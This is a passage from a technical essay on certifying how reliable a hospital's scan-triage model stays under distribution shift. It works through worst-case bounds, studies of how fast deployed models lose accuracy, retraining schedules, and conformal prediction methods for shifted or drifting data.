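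The draft certificate happens to exclude these scans because it names scanners A and B, but it would not exclude a new group of adult patients who had the same effect on the failure rate.

### Two worst-case bounds

The hospital can do this calculation only if it knows how often the model fails on the new scans. If it knows only how much the profile has changed, it can calculate a worst case.

Let F be the failure region, and let P and P′ be the old and new profiles, so that p = P(F) and p′ = P′(F). The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Since F is one such set, P′(F) cannot exceed P(F) by more than d, and therefore

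p′ ≤ p + d.

This assumes that the correct answers stay the same. In a version for learning from related data, *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) adds a term for the average change in those answers.

The bound is very weak for a strict certificate. With d = 0.001, p′ could be as high as 0.0010085, so the guaranteed R(30 days) is only about 0.002. The new scanner causes a change of exactly this size if its images look unlike any earlier ones, yet R in that example was 0.895. The guarantee is much lower because it has to hold even if the model misses an urgent finding on every scan from the new scanner. The month would then pass without a missed urgent finding only if nobody used the scanner, and with six scans expected, the chance of that is about 0.25%.

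The bound guarantees an R of 0.90 only if d is below about 9 in a million, which is one unfamiliar scan in 18 months. No hospital knows its patient mix that precisely. Even to show with 95% confidence that one recognisable kind of new scan is rarer than this, a hospital would have to check about 330,000 scans without finding one.

The other bound uses ratios instead of differences. Let W be the largest value of Op′(x)/Op(x), meaning the factor by which the most-increased kind of input has become more common. Then

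p′ = ∫ I(x) · [Op′(x)/Op(x)] · Op(x) dx ≤ W · p.

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives the same bound in terms of 1/W. Since R is approximately exp(−np) for n scans, multiplying p by W raises R to the power W. If no kind of scan becomes more than twice as common (W = 2), the hospital's R(30 days) is at least 0.95², or about 0.90. If the limit is ten times (W = 10), the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.60.

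This bound is most useful when p is very small. Ben-David notes that it can become meaningless if the error cannot fall below some level above zero. For example, a model with a 5% error rate and a ratio of 20 has a bound of 100%. The bound also gives no guarantee when there are inputs that the old profile did not include. For images from a new scanner, Op(x) is zero, so W is infinite even if there are only a few such images.

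The table applies both bounds to three changes, each starting from an R(30 days) of 0.95. In the second change, urgent scans look the same as before, and in the third, patients within each age group look the same as before.

| Change | Distance d | Ratio W | True R(30 days) | R guaranteed by d | R guaranteed by W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner supplies 1 scan in 1,000, with misses on 1% of them | 0.001 | infinite | 0.895 | 0.002 | 0 |
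| Urgent scans rise from 10% to 20% of the total | up to 0.1 | 2 | 0.90 | practically 0 | 0.90 |
| Patients over 75 rise from 20% to 30%, with the same miss rate as younger ones | up to 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | practically 0 | 0.93 |

The ratio bound is exact for the rise in urgent scans. Only an urgent scan can be a miss, so if urgent scans become twice as common, the failure probability doubles. This makes the ratio bound the more useful bound when familiar cases become more common.

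W is hard to know because it is a maximum over all inputs and so depends on even the rarest kinds of scan. A kind that used to occur once in a million scans could become 20 times as common without anybody noticing. Ben-David calls a limit on this ratio "a rather strong assumption" and reports that estimating the ratio from data may take unrealistically large samples. Several methods for reweighting old data or preparing a model for the worst case require such a ratio or a limit on the change.

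### A failure rate that rises during the month

Changes in the profile can also build up gradually. If the failure rate at time t is h(t), the reliability over an interval T is

R(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

For the hospital, h(t) is 200 scans a day times the current value of p, and h(t) starts at 0.0017 misses a day. The integral is the expected number of misses over the month, so R(T) depends only on the average rate. If the rate rises steadily to double its starting value by day 30, the average is 1.5 times the starting rate, and R falls from 0.95 to about 0.926. If the only change is the arrival of the new scanner on day 20, R is about 0.931. A steady rise would have to slightly more than triple the rate by day 30 to bring R below 0.90.

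The profile can also drift during the hospital's test, which takes nearly five years. A record with no misses bounds the average p over the test. If p doubled steadily during those years, it would end a third higher than that average. A test that appeared to establish an R of 0.95 for the next month would then support only about 0.934, even if p stopped rising.

Butler and Finelli explain that to measure a failure probability that varies over time, testers would have to put the system in a state typical of each moment of interest in its mission and test it there. Engineers can do this for a flight computer, at least in principle, because they can simulate the seventh hour of a flight before take-off. But the hospital cannot test its model in February on a random sample of the scans it will receive on 20 March.

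### Two futures with the same evidence

Even having those scans in advance would not be enough without the correct answers. Suppose the hospital has a certification procedure that issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time. The procedure can use every labelled scan up to the end of February and all 6,000 scans from March, but the March scans have no labels. Six of them come from a new scanner and look unlike anything in the archive, and the model marks all six as routine.

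Suppose scans of this new kind never show an urgent finding. The model then misses nothing on them, and R(30 days) is still about 0.95. If they always show one and the model misses every one, R(30 days) is about 0.002. The old data and the unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, so the procedure issues the certificate equally often in both. It may issue the certificate at most 5% of the time in the second case, where the certificate would be false. A procedure that meets this limit is almost useless, because it also issues the certificate at most 5% of the time in the first case, where the certificate would be true.

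A larger archive doesn't help, because none of its scans show which future will occur. The same argument applies if the equipment stays the same and the scans look the same as before, but radiologists might change what they count as urgent.

The bad future may be far-fetched, since there's no reason for every scan from a new machine to show an urgent finding. If a radiologist were confident that at most a tenth of them do, the R guaranteed by the total variation argument would rise from 0.002 to about 0.52, because the model can only miss a finding that is there. But the increase comes from her belief about the new patients rather than from the data, so the certificate would have to state that belief as an assumption.

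A similar argument applies to adapting a model to new conditions, which machine-learning researchers call domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider an algorithm that receives labelled examples from a source distribution (the old conditions) and unlabelled examples from a target distribution (the new ones). It may choose any classifier after seeing both. They examine three common assumptions:

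- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier from a given class has a low error on both.
- The change from source to target is a covariate shift, so any given input has the same correct label in both.

They prove that if only one of the other two assumptions holds alongside covariate shift, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without labelled examples from the target. So the hospital can't, in general, solve the problem by retraining its model on March's unlabelled scans.

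One example shows how little covariate shift guarantees. It uses evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0. The odd-numbered points form the source, and their correct label is always 0. The even-numbered points form the target, and their correct label is always 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. If the points are close enough together, any test that compares how many points fall in an interval will find almost no difference between the two sets. The classifiers in this example label everything to the left of some threshold 1 and everything else 0. The best one for the source labels everything 0, so it is wrong on nearly all of the target.

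Ben-David and colleagues also examine reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. They construct pairs of tasks that look the same from the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and greatly worsens it in the other.

### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

All of the ways around these results require either an assumption about the correct answers in the new conditions or some of those answers.

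One approach is to assume that the labelling rule stays the same and that no input becomes more than W times as common. The new failure rate p′ is then at most W times the old rate p, a bound that requires no data from the new conditions. This limits the failure rate of a model that already performs well under the old conditions, but it does not make it easy to train a new one. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under strong assumptions of this kind, the number of examples an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In a version of the result that Ben-David presents, no input is more than twice as common under the new conditions as under the old, and the algorithm knows a very simple class of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the new conditions. With a trillion possible inputs, it could still need about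 890,000 examples to have a 95% chance of an error below 5%.

Most of those examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data can be valuable when the other assumptions hold. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a related case in which the algorithm must choose its classifier from a fixed class, such as rules simple enough for people to read. It concludes that this problem may be solvable with unlabelled examples from the target but is provably unsolvable without them.

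An assessor can instead assume that the two distributions are similar and that one classifier would do well on both. The new error is then at most the old error plus A plus J, where A is a distance between the distributions and J is the lowest combined error that any classifier in the class achieves on the old and new conditions. A is less demanding than the total variation distance because it compares the distributions only on sets of inputs where two classifiers from the class disagree. If the class is simple enough, the assessor can estimate A from a reasonable number of unlabelled examples, but she needs labels from the new conditions to estimate J. For the hospital's strict certificate, A and J together would have to be below about 9 in a million, so this bound is much more useful for the looser definition of failure.

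A third possibility is to assume that similar inputs nearly always have the same correct label, which is close to the assumption behind Zhao and colleagues' cells. Ben-David gives a guarantee for a classifier that labels each new input like its nearest neighbour in the old data. The labelling rule has to stay the same, and the old data have to be reasonably common in every region where the new inputs are, but individual inputs can be new if they resemble old ones. The number of examples needed again rises steeply with the number of dimensions. With m labelled examples in D dimensions, one term in the error bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(D+1)). Halving that term takes 512 times as many examples in 8 dimensions and about 131,000 times as many in 16, the numbers of dimensions to which Zhao and colleagues compressed their images.

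The most direct solution is to get labelled examples from the new conditions. If the hospital takes its old p as known, R(30 days) stays at 0.90 or above as long as the model misses an urgent finding on no more than about 0.9% of the new scanner's images. By the zero-failure bound, about 330 labelled scans without a miss would show this with 95% confidence. At one scan every five days, the new scanner would take four and a half years to produce that many, so the hospital would have to get them before putting the scanner into use, for example from another hospital that already has one and sees similar patients.

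## How fast deployed models have lost accuracy

How long a certificate can last depends on how quickly models lose accuracy after deployment. Researchers usually measure this by freezing a model at a past date and scoring it on records from later months or years. Most of the declines they find are too slow to matter within 30 days, but sudden breaks can greatly reduce accuracy in that time.

### Two early surveys and their successors

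Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard model types on 32 datasets about weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random start date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from a later date. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at the start. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

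*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for reading tissue samples, points out that this figure does not estimate how many AI tools will degrade. Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, so their survey understates sudden drops in accuracy. They also kept only model-dataset pairs that predicted well at the start, which may exaggerate the decline because some of those good starting scores will have been luck.

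In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones in six tasks. With ordinary training, scores fell by between 4 percentage points for recognising land use in satellite images (58% to 54%) and 18 points for telling boys from girls in school yearbook portraits (98% to 80%). They reported an average drop of 20%, but their figures for ordinary training give about 15% of the starting score. They included only datasets with large, gradual drops, so the benchmark can't show how common such drops are.

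Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested many more types of model on two of these sources, the portraits and a collection of scientific preprints. On the portraits, the most accurate networks scored about 93% in the period they were trained on and lost 14 points in later years. A small, simple network started at 69% and lost 7 points. On sorting preprints by subject, most models lost about 3 points of AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model on a third dataset, Amazon reviews, but among the least stable on preprints.

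This supports Vela and colleagues' earlier finding that a neural network broke down after a year on weather data that a linear model handled well throughout. So the hospital can't assume its model will decline at the same rate as another, even one that reads the same scans, and the model with the best test score may not last the longest. The results for text may be too favourable because Holzinger and Colletti built most of their text models on an encoder released in 2019, so a model supposedly trained only up to 2005 had already benefited from later writing.

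### Slow decline and no decline

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured how models that predict suicide attempts aged on the records of a large US hospital group from 2005 to 2021. They compared each old model with a new one on the same year's patients and calculated how much of the new model's advantage over guessing the old one lacked:

(AUC_new − AUC_old) / (AUC_new − 0.5).

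Models trained on all earlier years lacked 5% of this advantage over chance after two years and 12% after eight. Models trained on a single year lacked more than 17% after eight years. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 5% loss would lower the AUC to about 0.785. Spread evenly over two years, that loss is about 0.2% of the advantage per month.

Other models hardly declined. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compares how well models predicted deaths in 2018 when each was trained on Hong Kong patients from a single year between 2008 and 2017. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 data had an AUC of 0.878. The best, with an AUC of 0.881, was trained on 2013 data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, describes four models that remained effective for more than a year after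 training and then needed retraining.

Slow decline therefore has little effect on a short certificate. If the hospital model's failure rate doubles steadily over two years, R(30 days) falls only from 0.95 to 0.949 in the first month. The danger is that the hospital could renew the certificate every month without new tests. R(30 days) would then be down to about 0.90 after two years, although no month would look much different from the one before. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for tracking such shifts, warns that gradual decline can go unnoticed until somebody reviews the model, and that developers who split old and recent data at random into training and test sets can overestimate how well a model will last.

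### Sudden breaks

Most of these studies simulate deployment on old records, but *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined an algorithm in actual use. The US Veterans Health Administration uses it to rank over 5 million patients by their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. The researchers recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked the outcomes the following March. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, about 18% died or entered hospital after each December from 2016 to 2018. This fell to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores and 14.3% for those of December 2020.

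The pandemic probably doesn't explain all of the largest drop, although Kolla and colleagues associate the change with it. That drop came between the December 2018 scores, where their pre-pandemic comparison ends, and the December 2019 scores, where their pandemic comparison starts. The outcomes for December 2019 were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached most of the United States.

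Other sudden changes in performance have clearer causes. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% early in the pandemic and that its users switched it off for a time. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, models trained before staff were reorganised had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 afterwards, which is worse than guessing. Adding data on staffing and operations raised one model's AUC to about 0.72. The largest drops can also come from small samples. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.59 in a year, but the later group had only 60 cases.

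A sudden drop in accuracy can invalidate a certificate that would still hold under a slow decline. If the hospital model's failure rate rose tenfold on day 15, R(30 days) would fall from 0.95 to about 0.75.

### Why an average curve hides the break

Curves of average performance by model age can make a sudden break look like slow decline. In ten years of data, for example, a single break in the middle might cost every model trained before it 10% of its accuracy, with no other change. Suppose a researcher trains a model on each year, tests it on every later year and averages the losses by age. Of the nine pairs of years that are one year apart, only one straddles the break, so the average loss at age one is 1.1%. Of the eight pairs two years apart, two straddle it, so the average loss is 2.5%. The average is 4.3% at three years, 6.7% at four and 10% at five. The average loss rises steadily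 with age even though accuracy fell only once, at the break.

Xiong and colleagues average over years in this way, and their data contain such a break. US hospitals changed their diagnostic coding system around 2015. On 2020 patients, models trained on all data up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888, against 0.824 for those trained on data up to 2015. Part of their ageing curve may therefore come from this one change. A hospital that knew the average loss after two years still wouldn't know whether to expect it gradually or in a single month.

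If breaks arrive at a constant average rate, the zero-failure bound also limits how likely the next one is. After two years without a break, the chance of one in the next month could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 58 months without a break, or nearly five years. If the hospital counts any month with a break as failed, a 5% chance of a break reduces an R of 0.95 without breaks to about 0.90, which only just meets its draft certificate. The combined confidence may be only 90%, because two separate bounds must both be true.

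### Seasons and growing variance

Vela and colleagues also found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even in flight and patient data with no obvious seasons. When they trained a network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, the cycle became stronger and its peaks higher. A 30-day certificate based on a test spread over a whole year can therefore be wrong for a particular month. If the hospital model has an R of 0.95 in an average month but fails three times as often in January, its R for January is 0.86. A certifier could detect this drop using data from earlier Januaries, but not using data from the preceding autumn.

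In some of the pairs, the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad cases widened. This matters most for the hospital's looser definition of failure, which allows 120 misses a month. A model that misses urgent findings on 1% of scans every month will practically always stay within the limit. If the model misses 0.5% in three months out of four and 2.5% in the fourth, its average is still 1%, but it will exceed the limit about one month in four.

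### When a decline is a failure

Whether a model got worse can depend on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023, on a total of 455,496 visits. The model ranked patients by chance of admission slightly better than in training. But its predicted probabilities drifted from actual admission rates, so its forecasts of the beds needed each day were off by 7.4 beds on average. In *From data to decisions*, a model predicting deaths from burns kept nearly all of its AUC on later patients but missed more of the deaths, though the sample is small enough that this could be chance.

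| Model | Measure that held up | Measure that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' risk (Kolla and colleagues) | Patients missed, as a share of all patients: 1.94% to 1.54% | High-risk patients who died or entered hospital: 18.3% to 14.3% |
| Emergency admissions (Williams and colleagues) | AUC: 0.860 to 0.875 | Average daily bed error: 0.04 to 7.4 beds |
| Burn deaths (*From data to decisions*) | AUC: 0.966 to 0.948 | Deaths missed: 22% to 32% |

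The veterans' algorithm always flags 10% of patients. At both the start and the end of the period, it flagged about 48% of those who died or entered hospital. The share of patients with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so a larger share of its flags were false, but it also missed fewer patients. If a failure means a missed patient, as it does in the hospital's certificate, the failure rate fell by about a fifth.

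Using a model can also change the outcomes it is scored against. The Veterans Health Administration introduced this version of the algorithm in January 2019. If doctors gave flagged patients extra care that kept them out of hospital, some correct warnings would have looked like false alarms. Researchers can't separate this effect from other causes using the published rates. At the hypothetical hospital, using the model could instead make it look better than it is, because a radiologist who trusts a "routine" label is more likely to miss what the model missed.

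Elapsed time can also be a poor guide to how much accuracy a model has lost. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model's risk estimates became clearly too extreme after a short interval, although its inputs had not changed detectably. The test for input changes could have missed small ones because it had only 152 later patients.

### Retraining on a schedule or when needed

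Retraining can slow these declines. Williams and colleagues reduced the average bed error to 4.5 by retraining quarterly and to 4.0 by retraining every six months, a difference that could be due to chance. The retrained models' bed errors still grew over the six years.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of maintaining a model that predicts loan defaults, using 1.35 million loans and nine yearly windows from 2010 to 2018. They define reliability in year t as a pair of numbers, the AUC (A_t) and the calibration error (C_t), which is the gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in the two combined:

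V = (1/8) · Σ (|A_t − A_{t−1}| + |C_t − C_{t−1}|).

Rahman and Tabassum's selective policy acts only when the inputs have drifted far enough, and its choice of action depends partly on the model's recent performance. Over the nine years, it retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks loans. They assign a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration, so the policy's updates add up to 7 units. They report a cost of 12, perhaps because they also count 5 units for the initial training.

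| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Selective | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

The selective policy achieved most of the gain in AUC with the least effort, but the evidence that it makes a model more reliable is weak. Yearly retraining gave better AUC and calibration, and smaller changes for the worse (0.0138 against 0.0166). Low volatility also isn't the same as reliability in the engineering sense, since a model that was equally useless every year would have zero volatility. The uncertainty ranges for the two policies' volatility are almost the same, at 0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the selective policy's thresholds using the same nine years that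 they report. Slightly different thresholds, which led to one fewer recalibration, gave a volatility of 0.0349, worse than never updating. They also assume that each year's defaults are known in time for the next decision, while real lenders wait months or longer for that information.

Fewer interventions would still be an advantage for certification, because each one changes the system and so ends its certificate. Yearly retraining would end the certificate nine times, compared with three times under the selective policy.

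### Choosing an interval

The hospital should choose an interval based on a model's worst past periods rather than its average decline, because an average can hide much larger drops. On the yearbook portraits, Yao and colleagues found an average accuracy of 79.5% in later years but only 63.1% in the worst one. To test a 30-day interval, the hospital would freeze models at many past dates and count the failures in the 30 days after each, using the certificate's definition of failure. It would accept the interval only if even the bad periods stayed within the limit. The test periods should include the same season in earlier years, and the interval should end before any change the hospital knows is coming, such as a new scanner or a new set of diagnostic codes.

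This works for the looser definition of failure, which gives about 60 misses in a typical month. Under the strict definition, a model that just meets the target misses about one finding every 20 months, so ten years would contain about six, far too few to show a trend.

The rule also tests earlier models built in the same way, because version 4.2 didn't exist five years ago and models built alike can age differently. A shorter interval leaves less time for a break but doesn't make the model better on day 1. An interval shorter than the wait for correct answers isn't useful. The hospital has them within a day, but a lender who renewed a certificate every month would do so before learning how the previous month's loans turned out.

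## Guarantees for changes of limited size or known form

Past records can suggest how long a model will stay reliable, but the next change may be unlike any on record. A certifier can therefore limit the certificate to certain changes, such as a shift only in the patients' age mix, or a shift in the whole patient mix of no more than a stated amount. Much of the mathematics for such limits extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s to attach a guaranteed error rate to the output of any model.

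### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the hospital model gives every scan an urgency score between 0 and 1 and marks it urgent if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold by ranking the scores of n old scans that are known to be urgent and were not used in training. If these and the next urgent scan are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next scan is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the k-th lowest old score, the chance of missing the next urgent scan is therefore k/(n + 1). With 999 old scans and the threshold at the 100th lowest score, the chance is 10%.

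*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes the general version of conformal prediction. A score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the old data, and the system outputs the set of all answers that fit well enough. If the answer is a number, the set can be the model's prediction plus or minus one of its larger errors on the old data. The probability that the set contains the correct answer, called coverage, is at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user chose.

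The guarantee holds for any model. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, calls this "certified reliability" and contrasts it with the "empirical reliability" of methods that often estimate uncertainty well but come with no guarantee. Neither term refers to a period of time. Huang warns that a poor model tends to produce sets too large to be informative. In the hospital example, the equivalent is a threshold so low that the model marks nearly every scan urgent.

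For the strict certificate, the hospital would set the threshold at the lowest score among the n old urgent scans. If 10% of scans show an urgent finding, the month will have 600 urgent scans. The model misses one of them only if the lowest of all n + 600 scores comes from that month, which has a chance of 600/(n + 600). Reducing that chance to 5% takes 11,400 old urgent scans, which would take 570 days to collect. Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior led to the same 570 days, because both calculations give t0/(t0 + t). But a fixed model can fail its test, while conformal prediction fits the threshold to the record and so always produces a guarantee, though the guarantee may be useless.

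This 5% is an average over all the sets of old scans the hospital might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too high. An interval certificate needs confidence in the threshold the hospital actually chose. Huang compared two methods in an image-segmentation test. One keeps a measure of severe errors within a limit on average, and the other is designed to keep it within the limit with 80% confidence. The method that controls only the average exceeded the limit more than 20% of the time.

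### Reweighting for a known change

Exchangeability fails as soon as the new scans come from a different mix. If the certifier knows how the mix has changed, she can correct for it. In a covariate shift, she gives each old scan x the weight w(x) = Op′(x)/Op(x), the factor by which scans like it have become more common. The weighted share of old scans that the model misclassified then estimates the new failure probability:

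p′ ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · I(x_i).

Tibshirani and colleagues apply the same weights to conformal prediction. Old scan i gets a share of w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)) in the ranking. The new scan x gets the remaining share and is treated as if it had the worst possible score. If scans like x were rare before, its share can be so large that the system has to include every possible answer.

They tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, split at random 5,000 times, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage when the test data came from the same mix as the old data, but 82.2% after they resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and wing shapes. Reweighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, but they used the exact weights, which they knew because they had created the shift.

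Reweighting also makes the evidence less precise, because a few heavily weighted scans can dominate the result. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of scans as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each scan's weight. If patients over 75 rise from 20% to 30% of the total, their scans get a weight of 1.5 and all others 0.875, so the effective number of scans is only about 6% below the actual number.

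A guarantee can need much more data than the rule of thumb suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group becomes 21 times as common and everything else hardly changes. The group must have grown from roughly 0.05% to 1% of inputs, so the rule of thumb reduces the effective sample size by about a sixth, but any bound that scales with the largest weight reduces it by a factor of 21. The paper compares ways to avoid this larger reduction and derives a certificate that holds with a stated confidence for a finite sample, even when the assessor has to estimate the weights.

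*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the same correction works for label shift, with weights based on how much more common each outcome has become. The hospital's certificate needs this correction because p rises in proportion to the share of urgent scans. The hospital can keep its threshold, which depends only on urgent scans, because those scans still look the same.

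Reweighting for a covariate shift assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, but a new head of radiology can change which answers count as correct. It also assumes that the old data could have included every kind of input in the new data, so it does not cover a new scanner. *KMM-CP* (2026), a recent version of the method, makes this second assumption too. The assessor also needs the weights on day 0, so the method suits planned changes, such as opening a clinic whose patients the hospital can describe in advance.

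### The worst case within a set distance

If nobody knows what form the change will take, a certifier can limit its size and assume the worst within that limit. The total variation and ratio bounds already do this. Another measure of size is the chi-square distance D, the average of (w(x) − 1)² over the old profile. It gives a bound in two steps. The average of w is 1, so

p′ − p = average of (w − 1)(I − p).

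By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of (w − 1)², which is D, times the average of (I − p)², which is p(1 − p). Therefore

p′ ≤ p + √(D · p(1 − p)).

If the distance compares scans together with their correct answers, the bound covers concept shift too.

For the hospital, p is 8.5 in a million. With D = 0.01, p′ can be as high as about 300 in a million, and the guaranteed R(30 days) falls from 0.95 to about 0.16. Even a small change can produce this D. If urgent scans rise from 10% to 13% of the total, D is 0.03²/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.01. Misses then become only 1.3 times as common, and the true R is about 0.935. The guarantee is much lower because it also has to cover a shift in which the very scans that the model misses become 35 times as common, which hardly affects D because those scans were so rare.

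Guaranteeing an R of 0.90 with D = 0.01 would require a model that misses about 3 findings in 100 million scans. By the zero-failure bound, the hospital would need more than 1,300 years of testing to verify that rate. A guarantee is achievable under the looser definition of failure, because any model with a true miss rate below about 0.8% would have at least a 95% chance of a good month under every shift with D up to 0.01.

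The chi-square distance is infinite if the new data include a kind of input that the old data could not. The Hellinger distance H avoids this, since it always lies between 0 and 1. Its square is 1 − ∫ √(Op(x) · Op′(x)) dx. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use it to certify models without looking inside them. Their bound on the error rate, rewritten with s = 1 − (1 − H²)², is

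p′ ≤ p + s(1 − 2p) + 2√(s(1 − s) · p(1 − p)),

provided that the distance is not too large. When a new scanner supplies one scan in 1,000 and its images are unlike any earlier ones, s is 0.001. The bound on p′ is then about 0.0012, which guarantees an R(30 days) of only about 0.001. For a model with a miss rate of 0.5%, however, the same scanner raises the bound to only about 1.0%, comfortably within the looser definition.

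Earlier certificates of this kind mostly used a different distance and required the model to respond smoothly to small changes in its input, which is hard to verify for a large network. Weber and colleagues require only that the loss has a maximum value, and they report the first useful certificates for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on two smaller datasets, and the error stayed within the certified limits.

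The actual errors were often well below those limits, partly because random shifts are seldom the worst case, and partly because the certificate covers every shift of a given size, even when only the class frequencies change. The limits were much closer to the actual errors in a test with coloured digits, where the model had learned to rely on colour and the shift reversed the colours.

A worst-case limit also works with conformal prediction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method by Cauchois and colleagues that sets a stricter target error rate than the user needs, so that the actual rate stays acceptable after any shift of limited size. By the chi-square bound, a hospital that could accept missing 10% of urgent scans would set a target of about 7.4% if D might reach 0.01.

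All of these methods take the size of the shift as given. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem.

### Slow drift

If conditions change gradually, recent scans are better evidence than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the assessor give each old case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which she has to fix without looking at the data. They prove that the loss of coverage is at most

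Σ w_i · d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. The assessor needs no exact weights and doesn't have to assume that the correct answers stay the same. If nothing changes, the loss is zero, so these weights do no harm to coverage, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also notes. By contrast, an assessor who reweights for a covariate shift that never happens has no guarantee at all, as Barber and colleagues point out.

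On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to the target. Barber and colleagues also give a tighter bound that compares the model's errors rather than the full data. This helps when the drift affects features that the model ignores.

Their bound shows how much drift the hospital could tolerate. Suppose the urgent scan k places back gets weight ρ^k, for some ρ below 1, and the distribution of urgent scans changes by at most ε from one to the next. The loss of coverage is then at most about 2ε/(1 − ρ). A smaller ρ reduces this loss but concentrates the weight on fewer scans, so the method cannot set a useful threshold for any error rate below 1 − ρ. With the best choice of ρ, the method guarantees a miss probability of at most about 2√(2ε) per urgent scan.

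If the mix moves by 1% a month, ε is 0.01/600, and the miss probability is guaranteed to be at most about 1.2%. Fixing the threshold on day 0 raises this limit by up to 2 percentage points by the end of the month, to about 3.2%, because the last scans are further from the old data. That is still far below the share of urgent scans that the looser definition allows to be missed. The strict definition allows about 85 in a million, which this method could guarantee only if the mix moved by less than about one part in two million a month.

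### Thresholds that adapt to errors

Gibbs and Candès drop the limit on the shift altogether and adjust the system after each answer. In their adaptive conformal inference, the system starts with a working error rate α_1. After each case it sets

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the working rate, which makes the next sets larger. If the working rate falls below 0, the next set includes every possible answer and cannot be wrong. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since errors are what pushes it down, there can't be many more of them than the target allows. After T cases, the average error rate differs from α by at most

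(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an adversary.

In one test, Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. It did well on all of them, even the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when the ordinary method failed. These results, measured over windows of 500 trading days, are much stronger than the mathematical guarantee. For this target and step size, the guarantee is that the average error rate over T days will be within 181/T of the target. This rules nothing out for the first 181 days, and it takes about 72 years of trading for the bound to shrink to one percentage point.

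For the hospital's looser definition, the method can do better than its published bound. Suppose the hospital aims for misses on 1% of all scans, starts at that rate and uses the same step size. The published bound allows 259 misses in 6,000 scans. But that bound covers miss rates both above and below the target, and the same proof limits the number of misses to αT + α_1/γ + 1, which is 63. This seems to guarantee a good month under any shift.

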